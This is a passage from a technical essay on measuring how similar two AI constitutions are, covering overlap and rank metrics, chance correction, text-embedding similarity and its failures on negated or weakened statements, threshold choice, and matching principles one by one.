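T, H, E1 and V are within three points of each other on menu A, as are H, T, V and E2 on menu B. With 139 votes per statement, we could reasonably call each group a tie. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) distinguishes several ways to handle ties. If the tied items really have the same rank, all four count from first place onward, and the example scores 0.74 at $p$ = 0.5. If a tie instead means that we don't know the true order, we can average RBO over all possible orders, which gives 0.34. A third variant also treats ties as uncertainty but corrects for the information they remove, which again gives 0.74.

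All of these are far from certain. At $p$ = 0.5, the score could vary from 0.13 to 0.96 with the order of the tied statements, so it depends mostly on differences in support that the votes can't establish.

Many people break ties with an arbitrary rule, such as the order of document IDs. Corsi and Urbano found that this inflates RBO scores, because the tied items then appear in the same order on both lists. Sorting tied statements alphabetically or by submission date would have the same effect. In Corsi and Urbano's comparisons of real search rankings with ties, the handling of ties changed RBO by more than 0.01 about 12% of the time. With artificial rankings, which were shorter and had more ties, it did so about 70% of the time.

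Their follow-up work on uncertainty describes a case where this would have changed a decision. Two versions of a search system had to produce nearly identical rankings, with an RBO of at least 0.99. Averaged over the possible orders of tied items, their RBO met this standard on 44 of 50 search topics, but with the least favorable order it did so on only 37. Corsi and Urbano recommend reporting the bounds alongside the average. They advise against the variant that corrects for lost information, because it can give a higher score than any actual order of the tied items would. They make the same objection to tau-b, the default in several popular statistics packages. That objection applies to the tau-b of 1 for menus A and B after rounding to the nearest ten points, because the votes don't show the order within each tie.

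### Distances between top-k lists

Another approach extends Kendall's count of reversed pairs to lists with different members. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, object to plain set overlap because it would treat two top-ten lists with the same items in opposite orders as very close. Ignoring order is a serious fault when comparing search results, but it is right for constitutions whose principles all have equal standing.

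Their distance covers every pair of items that appear on either list:

- If both items are on both lists, the pair costs 1 if the order differs and 0 otherwise.
- If both are on one list and only one of them is on the other, the missing item counts as ranked lower there. The pair costs 1 if this contradicts the first list.
- If each item is on a different list, the pair costs 1.
- If both are on one list and neither is on the other, the pair costs an adjustable penalty $q$, usually 0 or 1/2.

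The seven winners from menus A and B form 21 pairs. T and H add 1 to the distance because they are in opposite orders. E1 and V add 1 because E1 is above V on menu A but missing from B's top five. The four pairs that combine E1 or R with E2 or N add 1 each, and the pairs E1-R and E2-N add $q$ each. The total is $6 + 2q$. The maximum, for two lists of five with nothing in common, is $25 + 20q$, so the distance is 24% of the maximum if $q$ is 0 and 20% if $q$ is 1/2. A similar extension of Spearman's footrule, which places every missing item just below the end of the list, gives 10 out of a maximum of 30, or 33%.

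Subtracting these shares from 1 gives similarities of 0.76, 0.80 and 0.67, all well above the Jaccard index of 0.43. Most of that apparent agreement comes from assumptions about missing statements. Both samples voted on both members of only three of the 21 pairs (T-H, T-V and H-V). For the rest, the method assumes that a statement outside the top five has less support than one inside it. As with Dasdan's extended lists, this assumption is unfounded for E1 because menu B never offered it.

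The method also has a drawback for comparing a series of menus, because the distance between the first and last lists can exceed the sum of the distances between consecutive lists. Fagin and colleagues give an example with three lists of two items each. The distance is 1 from the first to the second and 2 from the second to the third, but at least 4 from the first to the third. The footrule with a fixed position for missing items doesn't have this problem.

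### Correcting for chance

None of the scores so far accounts for the overlap expected by chance. Suppose two runs each pick 70 statements at random from the same menu of 100. Each pick in the second run has a 70% chance of being in the first run's selection, so the expected overlap is 49 statements. The two selections would then contain 91 distinct statements, for a Jaccard index of about 0.54. That is higher than the 0.43 for menus A and B, even though both selections were random.

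If both runs select a fraction $f$ of a common menu at random, their Jaccard similarity will be around $f/(2-f)$. This is about 0.33 when they keep half the menu and about 0.05 when they keep a tenth. A cutoff that keeps many statements can therefore make an unstable process look stable.

The standard correction comes from research on feature selection, where an algorithm chooses which variables a predictive model should use. A slightly different sample of data can lead it to choose different variables, much as a second run of a public process can choose different statements. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, starts from a general formula:

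$$\frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}{\text{maximum overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}$$

To find the expected overlap, colour the $k$ items in the first selection black and the other $n-k$ white, then draw $k$ items at random without replacement. The number of black items drawn follows the hypergeometric distribution, whose mean here is $k^2/n$. The maximum overlap is $k$, so an observed overlap of $r$ gives

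$$I = \frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n} = \frac{rn - k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

Kuncheva's index is 1 for identical selections and averages 0 for random ones. If the two selections of 70 shared 60 statements, Jaccard would be 0.75, but Kuncheva's index would be (60 - 49)/(70 - 49) = 0.52. Kuncheva also compared ten random orderings of the same items at every possible cutoff. Her index stayed near zero, while Jaccard rose as the selections grew.

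Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, describe Jaccard and Kuncheva's index as the most widely accepted measures for comparing selected sets, but there are many others. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, tested 15 against five requirements:

1. The measure should work for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
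2. It should rise as the average overlap rises.
3. Its upper and lower limits shouldn't depend on the size of the menu or of the selections.
4. It should reach its maximum if, and only if, all the sets are identical.
5. Its expected value for random selections should be constant.

None of the 15 measures met all five criteria. Jaccard and Dice failed only the fifth. Kuncheva's index failed the first because it requires every selection to have the same size. That requirement would be a problem for a process with a fixed cutoff score, where the number of selected statements varies from run to run.

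Nogueira and colleagues then proposed a measure and proved that it meets all five. It compares how much each statement's selection varies across runs with the variation expected from random selections of the same average size. If every run selects the same number of statements, the result equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of runs. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, if we treat each run as a rater who labels every statement "selected" or "not selected". This equivalence lets us calculate confidence intervals, but they are approximations that improve with the number of runs, so they would be of little use with only two.

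Nogueira and colleagues also repeat a warning that, with so many measures available, researchers may choose, perhaps unintentionally, the one that makes their own method look most stable. Even with the top five unchanged and no ties, the similarities for menus A and B range from 0.42 to 0.80. An organiser who wanted to reassure the public could quote only the 0.80 without making an arithmetical error, so it would be better to choose the measure before seeing the votes.

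### A correction for two different menus

Kuncheva's index and the measure from Nogueira and colleagues both assume that every selection comes from one common pool. Menus A and B are different pools, so it isn't clear what the pool size $n$ should be. Each menu has eight statements, but if $n$ is 8, the expected overlap is 25/8 = 3.1 and the index is -0.07, slightly worse than chance. That is too low, because it assumes that the same eight statements were available in both runs. The two menus have 11 distinct statements between them, and if $n$ is 11 the index is 0.27, but this is also wrong because nobody could choose from all 11.

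The following adaptation is new here and does not come from the feature-selection literature. Suppose menu A has $n_A$ statements, of which the public selects $k_A$, and menu B has $n_B$ and $k_B$. If $m$ statements appear on both menus, each has a chance of $k_A/n_A$ of being in a random selection from A and $k_B/n_B$ of being in one from B. The expected overlap is

$$E = m \cdot \frac{k_A}{n_A} \cdot \frac{k_B}{n_B}$$

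In the example, the overlap expected by chance is 5 × (5/8)² = 1.95. The largest possible overlap is five, because both samples could have selected all five shared statements. The observed overlap is three, so the corrected score is (3 - 1.95)/(5 - 1.95) = 0.34. If the menus were identical and both samples selected the same number of statements, the formula would reduce to Kuncheva's.

When the menus are this small, a positive score can still be due to chance. Random selections of five from each menu would share three or more statements 24% of the time. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from work on Fleiss' kappa in which anything below 0.40 is poor agreement. That label would be misleading here because the scale assumes that all raters judged the same items, and the samples given menus A and B could not have agreed on R or N.

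The choice of maximum also matters more than it does with a single pool. Suppose A and B had only two statements in common and the public selected both from each menu. With a maximum of two, the corrected score would be 1, even though the two principle sets differed in three of their five members. This breaks the fourth requirement of Nogueira and colleagues. With a maximum of five, the size of the sets, the score would be 0.29, the highest that any vote could produce. A maximum of two suits a test of whether the public chose consistently from what it was offered, and a maximum of five suits a test of whether the two constitutions are the same. If the menus have no statements in common, the score is undefined (0/0) with the first kind of maximum and always zero with the second.

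The same reasoning works for rank-biased overlap (RBO). Corsi and Urbano point out that RBO has no known reference value for chance, unlike a correlation, where zero has a clear meaning, but we can calculate one for two finite menus. If both orders are random, the expected agreement at depth $d$ is $md/(n_A n_B)$, or $5d/64$ in the example. With these agreements, the formula for the top fives gives an RBO of 0.32 at $p$ = 0.9 and 0.15 at $p$ = 0.5. The observed scores of 0.59 and 0.42 are each about 0.27 above chance, so most of the difference between them comes from the choice of $p$.

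### Rejected or never offered

We can separate statements that lost the vote from those that were never on the menu by recalculating the overlap using only the shared statements. Both samples selected T, H and V and rejected M and J, so the Jaccard index for the five shared statements is 1. If each sample had picked three of the five at random, they would have picked the same three one time in ten.

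The whole gap between 0.43 and 1 therefore comes from E1, R, E2 and N, each of which was on only one menu. If a shared statement had won on one menu and lost on the other, its support on each would help explain why. A fall in support would suggest that people had answered the question differently, whereas steady support would mean that the statement had lost to stronger ones.

The second score is not enough evidence of stability on its own. It shows that the samples behaved consistently on the shared statements, but it leaves out the contradiction between R and N. The first score counts E1 and E2 as a disagreement even though they are equivalent. Feature selection has a similar problem. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (He and Yu, 2018) explains that when many features are highly correlated, an algorithm may select different ones under different settings. One remedy it describes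 is to treat each group of related features as a single unit. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses how to measure stability when features are correlated. Applying either idea to a constitution requires a way to decide which statements mean the same thing.

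## Comparing meaning with text embeddings

Before counting E1 and E2 as one principle, we need a way to judge that "admit mistakes" and "acknowledge when it is wrong" mean the same thing. The usual automatic method relies on text embeddings. An encoder, which is a type of language model, converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The standard measure of how close two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are is the cosine of the angle between them:

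$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The texts don't need to share any words, so we can compare the winners from two menus with no statements in common, or two constitutions from different editors.

### Four scores for a pair of sets

A cosine compares two texts, so comparing two sets requires a rule for combining many cosines. For the top fives from menus A and B, suppose an encoder gives E1 and E2 a cosine of 0.82 and R and N a cosine of 0.87. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) reports these values, the first for two texts that agree in different words and the second for two that disagree in nearly the same words. Every other pair of different statements gets an invented value of 0.30.

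The simplest score is the cosine of the averages. If $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average embeddings of sets $A$ and $B$,

$$C(A,B) = \cos(\bar a, \bar b)$$

For the two top fives, this is 0.97. Averaging removes most of what is distinctive about each principle and keeps what the principles have in common, which in a constitution may be little more than the general subject of how an AI should behave. If every pair of different principles has a cosine of $c$, two sets of $n$ principles with nothing in common score

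$$\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}$$

When $c$ is 0.30, the similarity is 0.68 for sets of five and 0.97 for sets of 75. Two long constitutions with no principles in common could therefore look as similar as the top-five sets from A and B.

Another option is to average the cosines of all pairs. Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026), in *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union*, used both methods to compare encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories with the EU's AI Act. Deontological ethics, which is about duties, came closest to the Act with all eight encoders and every method. The order of the other two theories, consequentialism and virtue ethics, depended on whether the calculation used whole documents or smaller pieces. The mean over all pairs is a poor choice for constitutions because it is low for any varied set. The top five from menu A would score only 0.44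 against themselves and 0.43 against the top five from menu B.

We can keep the principles separate by finding the nearest principle in the other set for each one and averaging those similarities:

$$N(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\max_{b \in B}\cos(a,b)$$

This gives 0.94 in both directions for the example, but the two directions can differ a lot. If set B consisted of five rewordings of T, every principle in B would have a close neighbor in A, while most principles in A would have none in B. The formula also doesn't account for how many principles share the same neighbor, so it is worth reporting both directions.

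A third score is the share of principles with a neighbor at or above some threshold $t$:

$$S_t(A \to B) = \frac{|\{a \in A : \max_{b \in B}\cos(a,b) \ge t\}|}{|A|}$$

The share of principles that have a counterpart is easy to explain to the public ("90% of the principles have a counterpart"), but it does not show how close each counterpart is. A small change in one cosine similarity can also turn a match into a non-match.

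Optimal transport treats each set as a total weight of 1, spread evenly over its principles, and finds the cheapest way to move the weight of one set onto the other. Moving weight from $a_i$ to $b_j$ costs 1 minus their cosine. If $F_{ij}$ is the amount moved between them,

$$OT(A,B) = \min_{F \ge 0}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)), \qquad \sum_j F_{ij}=\frac{1}{|A|},\quad \sum_i F_{ij}=\frac{1}{|B|}$$

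This is a distance, so identical sets score 0. When the sets are the same size, the plan with the smallest total distance can always pair the principles one to one. In the example, it pairs E1 with E2 and R with N, for a total of (0.18 + 0.13)/5 = 0.06.

Optimal transport has to match all the weight in one set to weight in the other, so it reacts to repetition, which the nearest-neighbor scores ignore. Suppose one set contains T and V, while the other contains T, V and a duplicate of V. Every principle has a perfect match, but the transport cost is 0.12 because T has half the weight in the first set and only a third in the second. That may be what we want if repeating a principle gives it more influence on the model. If it doesn't, the cost partly reflects whether the editors merged duplicates. Like the nearest-neighbor scores, optimal transport ignores whether the principles in a set work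 together and relies on cosines that can be wrong.

| Score | Top fives from A and B | With J instead of N | 75 principles, one replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the averages | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.9996 |
| Mean similarity to the nearest principle | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.991 |
| Share with a neighbor at 0.80 or above | 100% | 80% | 98.7% |
| Optimal transport cost | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.009 |

In the last column, two constitutions of 75 principles differ in only one, and the cosine between different principles is still 0.30. All four scores are nearly perfect, even if the missing principle was the only one about self-harm. Also reporting the lowest nearest-neighbor similarity, which would be 0.30, would reveal the difference and identify the missing principle.

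The "J instead of N" column is more worrying. In it, B has a principle about humor and none about drugs. By all four scores, this version of B is further from A than the actual B, which contradicts A about drugs.

Correcting for chance doesn't help much. If we pick five statements at random from each menu, the mean similarity to the nearest principle averages 0.66. Subtracting this baseline and rescaling, as in Kuncheva's formula, lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.82. The score remains high because the corrected measure still counts R and N as a close match.

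### How well cosine predicts agreement

The usefulness of these scores depends on which kind of similarity the cosine measures. Blair and colleagues distinguish semantic similarity from preferential similarity. Semantic similarity is high when two texts discuss the same thing in similar language, and preferential similarity is high when someone who holds the view in one text would endorse the other. Encoders are mostly trained on tasks that reward semantic similarity, such as finding documents that answer a search query.

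The team tested how much preferential similarity text embeddings capture anyway, using 11 datasets from online deliberation with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Five were Polis conversations on topics such as Brexit and a universal basic income. Three came from Remesh, another platform where participants vote on each other's answers. The other three were surveys, two about abortion and one about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. All the participants had written something and voted on or rated other statements.

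These data offer a reasonable case for embeddings, because encoders given none of the votes can predict some of them. For the Polis and Remesh datasets, the team sorted statements into fifths by their cosine similarity to a participant's own text. With all four encoders they tried, approval rose steadily from the farthest fifth to the nearest, by about 15 to 20 percentage points in total.

The team also built triplets, each containing a participant's own text, a statement the participant preferred and one they liked less. An encoder gets a triplet right if the preferred statement has the higher cosine similarity with the participant's text. The four encoders got 58% to 65% of the triplets right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

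That success could have two sources. Blair and colleagues model an embedding as having a preference part, made up of the few directions that carry stance and values, and a remainder that carries topic, wording and style. If $a_S$ and $x_S$ are the preference parts of two embeddings of length 1 and $a_\perp$ and $x_\perp$ are the remainders, the cosine is a simple sum:

$$\cos(a,x) = a_S \cdot x_S + a_\perp \cdot x_\perp$$

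Cosine similarity gives similarity of opinion and similarity of wording the same weight, though only opinion matters for agreement. In ordinary discussions, people who share an opinion often express it in similar words, so a score that mostly reflects wording can still predict votes fairly well.

### The same words with the opposite stance

To separate the two terms, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write two versions of participants' texts, one that kept the opinion but changed the words and one that reversed the opinion but kept most of the words. The values of 0.82 and 0.87 come from one original and its two rewrites. The original said that something should be legal and that "Religion has no place in politics". The reversed version changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", and scored 0.87 against the original. The agreeing version, which called for secular legislation free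 of religious influence, scored 0.82.

On 875 such triplets, the encoders did much worse than on the natural ones:

| Encoder | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

The best encoder did no better than chance. The BGE and mpnet encoders chose the reversed text more than 90% of the time.

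Blair and colleagues infer that the preference signal in natural data comes almost entirely from features that merely accompany preferences. This inference may go slightly too far. When they checked triplets made with the same prompt, the reversed texts had an average word-level Jaccard index of 0.70 with the original, and the agreeing texts only 0.12. Because the reversed texts share so many more words with the original, an encoder could represent stance quite well and still fail on these triplets.

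Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared paraphrases and reversals with equal word overlap. The two strongest of nine encoder setups, one of them a BGE model, gave the paraphrase the higher cosine similarity 79% to 90% of the time. The test was small, with ten pairs for each combination of stance and overlap, all labelled by one person. The results suggest that some encoders represent stance, but that differences in wording easily outweigh it.

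Equal overlap is unlikely with two menus, because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and restate it by changing nearly all the words. In the texts Frias studied, natural reversals had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had one of about 0.06. R and N are a natural reversal, and E1 and E2 are a restatement, so the example has the combination that encoders handle worst.

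Researchers have known about the problem with negation for years. Introne (2023), in *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter*, found a cosine of 0.9 between "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real", using the same mpnet encoder that got 8.2% on the hard triplets. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, took a long sentence from US federal regulations stating that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the denial scored as more similar than the harmless rewording.

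Embeddings can handle some changes in meaning even worse than negation. Frias examined a safety check in a working software system that was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. It raised an alarm when the cosine fell below 0.60, and it missed all 56 damaging changes in the test. One of them turned an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, with a cosine of 0.96. The check did worst on quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". In one of two test sets, every weakened instruction had a higher cosine with its original than every faithful rewrite did.

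This matters for constitutions because principles often differ in strength. The cosine similarity between a prohibition and the preference that Anthropic's editors turned it into would probably be high. If every principle begins with the standard phrase "Choose the response that", the shared words are also likely to raise the similarity between unrelated principles, so it would be safer to remove that phrase before computing the embeddings.

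Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, raise a more general doubt about whether close embeddings contain the same information. Using four language models, they embedded each sentence in three ways: by averaging over its tokens (words or pieces of words), by using a marker that stands for the whole sentence, and by using one random token. They then tested the embeddings on 216 language tasks. In two of the models, Electra and DeBERTa, the average and marker embeddings were almost at right angles but performed about equally well. In RoBERTa, all three embeddings were close together but performed very differently.

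Nastase and Merlo's explanation is that linguistic information is in weighted combinations of many dimensions, which cosine doesn't pick out. I would give this less weight here than the tests with reversed statements, because they compared different embeddings of the same sentence, whereas anyone comparing constitutions would embed every principle in the same way. They also used general models without extra training for sentence similarity.

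### Retraining the encoder or learning from votes

If wording has too much weight, one remedy is to train the encoder to rely on it less. In a triplet, let $\Delta_S$ be the preference part's contribution to the agreeing text's lead over the reversed one, and $\Delta_T$ the contribution of everything else. Blair and colleagues consider scores of the form $\Delta_S + \lambda\Delta_T$, where $\lambda = 1$ is ordinary cosine, and measure the expected error with a standard loss function:

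$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-(\Delta_S+\lambda\Delta_T)}\right)\right]$$

They prove that if $\Delta_T$ favors the wrong text on average, even when the preference parts are held fixed, every $\lambda$ in $[0, 1)$ has a lower expected error than cosine. This is because the loss is convex in $\lambda$ and already rising at $\lambda = 0$, so it keeps rising until $\lambda = 1$. Training on hard triplets should therefore push an encoder to give wording less weight.

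Each encoder was retrained briefly on synthetic triplets about political and social issues, with no data from the 11 test datasets. The best encoder, sentence-T5-XL, needed only 750 triplets. Its accuracy rose from 48.3% to 80.0% on the hard triplets and from 65.2% to 68.6% on the natural ones. The e5 encoder improved even more on the hard triplets, from 26.7% to 78.7%, but BGE and mpnet reached only 32.8% and 27.4%, so they still chose the reversed text most of the time. Training has to stop early, because an encoder that learned these triplets too well would start to treat different wording as a sign of agreement.

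Retraining helped least on the survey about chatbot personalization, the dataset closest to AI constitutions. Accuracy on its natural triplets fell from 69.7% to 65.9% after retraining, though it rose by 0.4 points in a separate analysis that weighted every participant equally. The synthetic training data covered political and social issues, so a version trained on statements about AI behavior might do better, but nobody seems to have tried it.

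*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) takes a similar approach, retraining encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Hedging is relevant to constitutions because principles can differ in strength as well as contradict each other.

When votes on the topic are available, Blair and colleagues have a simpler remedy that leaves the encoder unchanged. They learn a matrix $L$ that reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, chosen so that people's votes depend on distance:

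$$U(a,x) = -\|L^{\top}a - L^{\top}x\|^2$$

Here $a$ is the embedding of a participant's own text, $x$ is a statement, and a higher $U$ predicts stronger support. This projection, fitted separately to each dataset, reached 77.6% on natural triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, though its training data contained no hard triplets. About 50 triplets from a topic were enough for it to match the retrained encoder on natural data. Applying the projection to the retrained encoder raised the score on hard triplets to 87.4%. In the example about religion and politics, the similarity of the reversed text fell to -0.74 and that of the agreeing text rose to 0.99.

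A public process on Polis already collects the data needed for the projection, since many participants both write statements and vote. But I doubt that preferential similarity is quite what we want when comparing constitutions. Among people who saw menu A, T (truthfulness) has 93% support and H (discouraging self-harm) has 92%, so at least 85% must agree with both. A projection trained on votes could learn to put the two close together because the same people approve of both. That would be fine for predicting votes, but replacing one with the other would change the constitution. The risk is greatest for statements with broad support, which are the ones a consensus-based process selects.

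*Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) compares what statements logically imply instead of using cosine similarity. It uses a language model to split each argument into premises and a conclusion, then calculates one Jaccard index for the premises and another for the consequences of the conclusions. Statements count as the same if each entails the other. Most principles have no stated premises, so only the second index would apply. Under the paper's definition, "Be honest and polite" has four distinct consequences (be honest, be polite, be at least one of these, be both) and "be honest" has one, so their similarity would be 1/4. R and N would have no consequences in common and would score 0. E1 and E2 would score 1 if the software recognised that they were equivalent.

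In a classification test on 1,137 arguments, these logical embeddings achieved F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the classifier, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for an OpenAI text encoder. But entailment is hard to recognise reliably. When Frias tried an entailment model in place of cosine similarity, it did well on one set of instructions but little better than chance on another set written separately.

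### Choosing a threshold

The share of matched principles is the easiest score to report, but someone has to choose the threshold. With the original cosines for the example, no choice gives the right answer:

| Threshold | Pairs accepted besides T, H and V | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | E1 with E2, R with N | 100% |
| 0.85 | R with N | 80% |
| 0.90 | None | 60% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the two top fives look identical, although R and N contradict each other. At 0.85, the share is 80%, which happens to match a human reader's count of four shared principles. But this threshold treats the contradiction as agreement and the paraphrase as a difference, and the percentage alone doesn't show these errors.

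Retraining would help, but only by a small margin. In the example about religion and politics, the retrained encoder gave the reversed text 0.79 and the agreeing text 0.81. If R and N scored 0.79 and E1 and E2 scored 0.81, a threshold of 0.80 would produce the correct pairs, but 0.78 or 0.82 would not.

Blair and colleagues mostly tested whether encoders put statements in the right order for each participant. An encoder can do this without its distances having a fixed meaning. They acknowledge this limit but also report some evidence that the distances are informative. In the three surveys, where participants rated statements from 0 to 6, the rank correlation between cosine and rating was 0.25 to 0.44 with the original encoder, 0.39 to 0.61 after retraining, and 0.33 to 0.72 with the projection. However, these correlations don't identify the cosine at which two principles become equivalent.

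Frias tested five thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.95, taken from existing software or vendors' recommendations, with each of the nine encoder setups on two tasks. The best combination had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) of 70%, and the median was 52.5%, barely above chance. The best thresholds for pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording typically differed by about 0.26. A comparison of two menus will usually contain both types of pair, so a single threshold will be wrong for at least one of them.

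Thresholds don't transfer well between encoders or subjects. Albayrakoglu and Aydin combined rankings instead of scores because their eight encoders used such different scales. Kersting and colleagues, who were promoting an alternative to cosine, needed a cutoff of 0.20 in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) to detect unsupported answers about federal regulations, but 0.42 to detect new material in literature.

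It can be unclear whether a reported threshold is a minimum similarity or a maximum distance. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a study of how to derive principles for an AI from people's reasons and values, reports a "similarity threshold of 0.3" for merging only near-identical principles. Taken literally, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.3 would merge almost everything. The number makes more sense as a maximum distance, which would correspond to a minimum cosine of 0.7 if distance is 1 minus the cosine.

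Anyone reporting a matched share should therefore name the encoder, say whether the threshold is a similarity or a distance, and calibrate the threshold on statements about AI behavior, for example by editing them in ways that have a known effect on their meaning. Publishing the matched pairs also helps. Two sets of 75 principles produce at most 75 nearest-neighbor pairs in each direction, which is few enough for a person to read. Anyone who read the list for menus A and B would see that R and N are opposites.

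## Matching principles one by one

The best-known comparison of two AI constitutions used human readers rather than embeddings. It found "roughly 50% overlap" between the 75 principles from a public process and the 58 that Anthropic's staff wrote.

### What the 50% figure leaves open

Huang and colleagues had team members independently tag the principles in both lists with one- or two-word summaries, such as "objectivity", and note which principles overlapped. The team then discussed the edge cases until they agreed. For example, they counted the public constitution's principle against sexual harassment as a borderline match, because the nearest principle in Anthropic's list is to choose the response that is "least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". They gave no formula for the percentage and didn't report how often the taggers agreed before their discussion. Anthropic printed the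 overlapping public principles in bold, but didn't say which of its own principles each one overlaps with.

It isn't clear what the 50% is a percentage of. The team had ensured that each constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. If the constitutions shared half their ideas, the Dice coefficient would be 0.5 and the Jaccard index would be 0.33. If the 50% was a Jaccard index, they shared about 63 of their 95 ideas, or two-thirds.

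Counting principles instead of ideas would change the result again, because each list repeats different ideas. Five of the public principles contain "truth", "truthful" or "honest", even after the editors merged duplicates. "Harmless" appears in six of Anthropic's. Four consecutive Anthropic principles are about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures, which the public list never mentions. These count as four differences if we count principles, but perhaps only one if we count ideas.

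Short tags also tend to capture a principle's topic rather than what it requires. Huang and colleagues cite "the good of humans/humanity" as an example of an overlap. The public principle is to choose the response that "most contributes to the good of humans", and Anthropic's is to choose the one implying that the AI "only has desires for the good of humanity". The first concerns a response's effects and the second concerns the desires it implies the AI has, so a response could satisfy one and not the other.

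The standard for a match made a large difference in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which compared the criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of 82 scientific papers. A single AI reviewer covered 64% of a human reviewer's points when criticizing the same part of the paper counted as a match, but 27% when only the same criticism counted. A second human reviewer covered 44% and 26%, so the AI reviewer's much greater overlap with humans nearly disappeared under the stricter standard. Tags like "harassment" are closer to the looser standard, so the 50% may measure overlap in topics more than in requirements.

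The human comparison also helps show what counts as high. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) uses the same kind of comparison. It measured how many of GPT-4's comments matched a human reviewer's and how many of one human's comments matched another's, with the human lists cut to the same length as GPT-4's. There is no such comparison for the 50% figure, and no repeat-run baseline for the public process.

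### Turning the count into an algorithm

To make a count like this reproducible, we can give every pair of principles a similarity and choose a threshold above which two principles may be matched. The two constitutions have 75 × 58 = 4,350 pairs. If we draw a line between the members of each pair that passes, we get what mathematicians call a bipartite graph, in which every line connects a principle in one set to a principle in the other. A one-to-one matching is a selection of these lines in which no principle appears twice, and a maximum matching has as many lines as possible. If it has $r$ lines, the matched versions of the Jaccard and Dice scores are

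$$J = \frac{r}{|A|+|B|-r}, \qquad D = \frac{2r}{|A|+|B|}$$

Chen, Gantt and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction*, show that many scores used in language processing have this structure. Their general formula looks for the matching $M$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\Sigma(A,B) = \max_{M}\sum_{(a,b)\in M}\phi(a,b)$$

If the similarity $\phi$ is 1 for identical wording and 0 otherwise, $\Sigma$ is the ordinary overlap, so comparing selected statements exactly is a special case. If $\phi$ is 1 for every pair above the threshold, $\Sigma$ equals $r$. If $\phi$ is graded, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one-to-one matching efficiently.

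For menus A and B, three statements match exactly. Pairing E1 with E2 makes four matches and raises the Jaccard index from 0.43 to 4/6 = 0.67. Wrongly pairing R with N as well raises it to 1. With graded similarities and the cosines from the previous section, the total is 3 + 0.82 + 0.87 = 4.69 and the index is 0.88. The contradictory pair, R and N, adds slightly more to the total than the paraphrases E1 and E2.

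Two runs of menu A would have an average Jaccard index of about 0.87, so the correct matching closes a little over half the gap between the menus' similarity and that baseline. The different wording of E1 and E2 accounts for that part of the apparent instability, and R and N account for the rest.

Greedy pairing is a simpler alternative to maximum matching. It pairs the two most similar principles, removes them, and repeats until no pair above the threshold is left, but it can miss matches. Suppose one set contains "be honest and polite" and "be honest", and the other contains "be honest and courteous" and "be polite". Greedy pairing would first match the two compound principles, because they are almost synonymous. That leaves "be honest" and "be polite", which don't match, so the Jaccard index is 1/3. A maximum matching would pair "be honest and polite" with "be polite" and "be honest" with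 "be honest and courteous", for an index of 1.

The higher score is arguably the right one, since both sets require only honesty and politeness. But it comes from two pairs whose principles aren't equivalent, while the greedy method found the only equivalent pair.

### When one principle covers several

One-to-one matching also works badly when two teams of editors divide the same material differently. In the public process, the editors turned ten statements about objectivity into four principles, with one statement contributing to two of the principles. Three statements about kindness became a principle that the AI should be "kind, honest, objective, and helpful", although the list has other principles on honesty, objectivity and helpfulness. Anthropic's constitution has 95 ideas in 58 principles, about 1.6 ideas per principle, compared with 1.3 in the public's 75. Even if both contained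 exactly the same ideas, one-to-one matching could produce at most 58 pairs, for a Jaccard index of at most 58/75 = 0.77.

One fix is to let several principles match the same one. The public constitution has three separate principles about discouraging self-harm, not encouraging users to hurt themselves or others, and not causing harm. Another team might have merged them into "avoid causing or encouraging any harm". One-to-one matching would then leave two of the three without a counterpart, giving a Jaccard index of 1/3, while many-to-one matching would cover all three.

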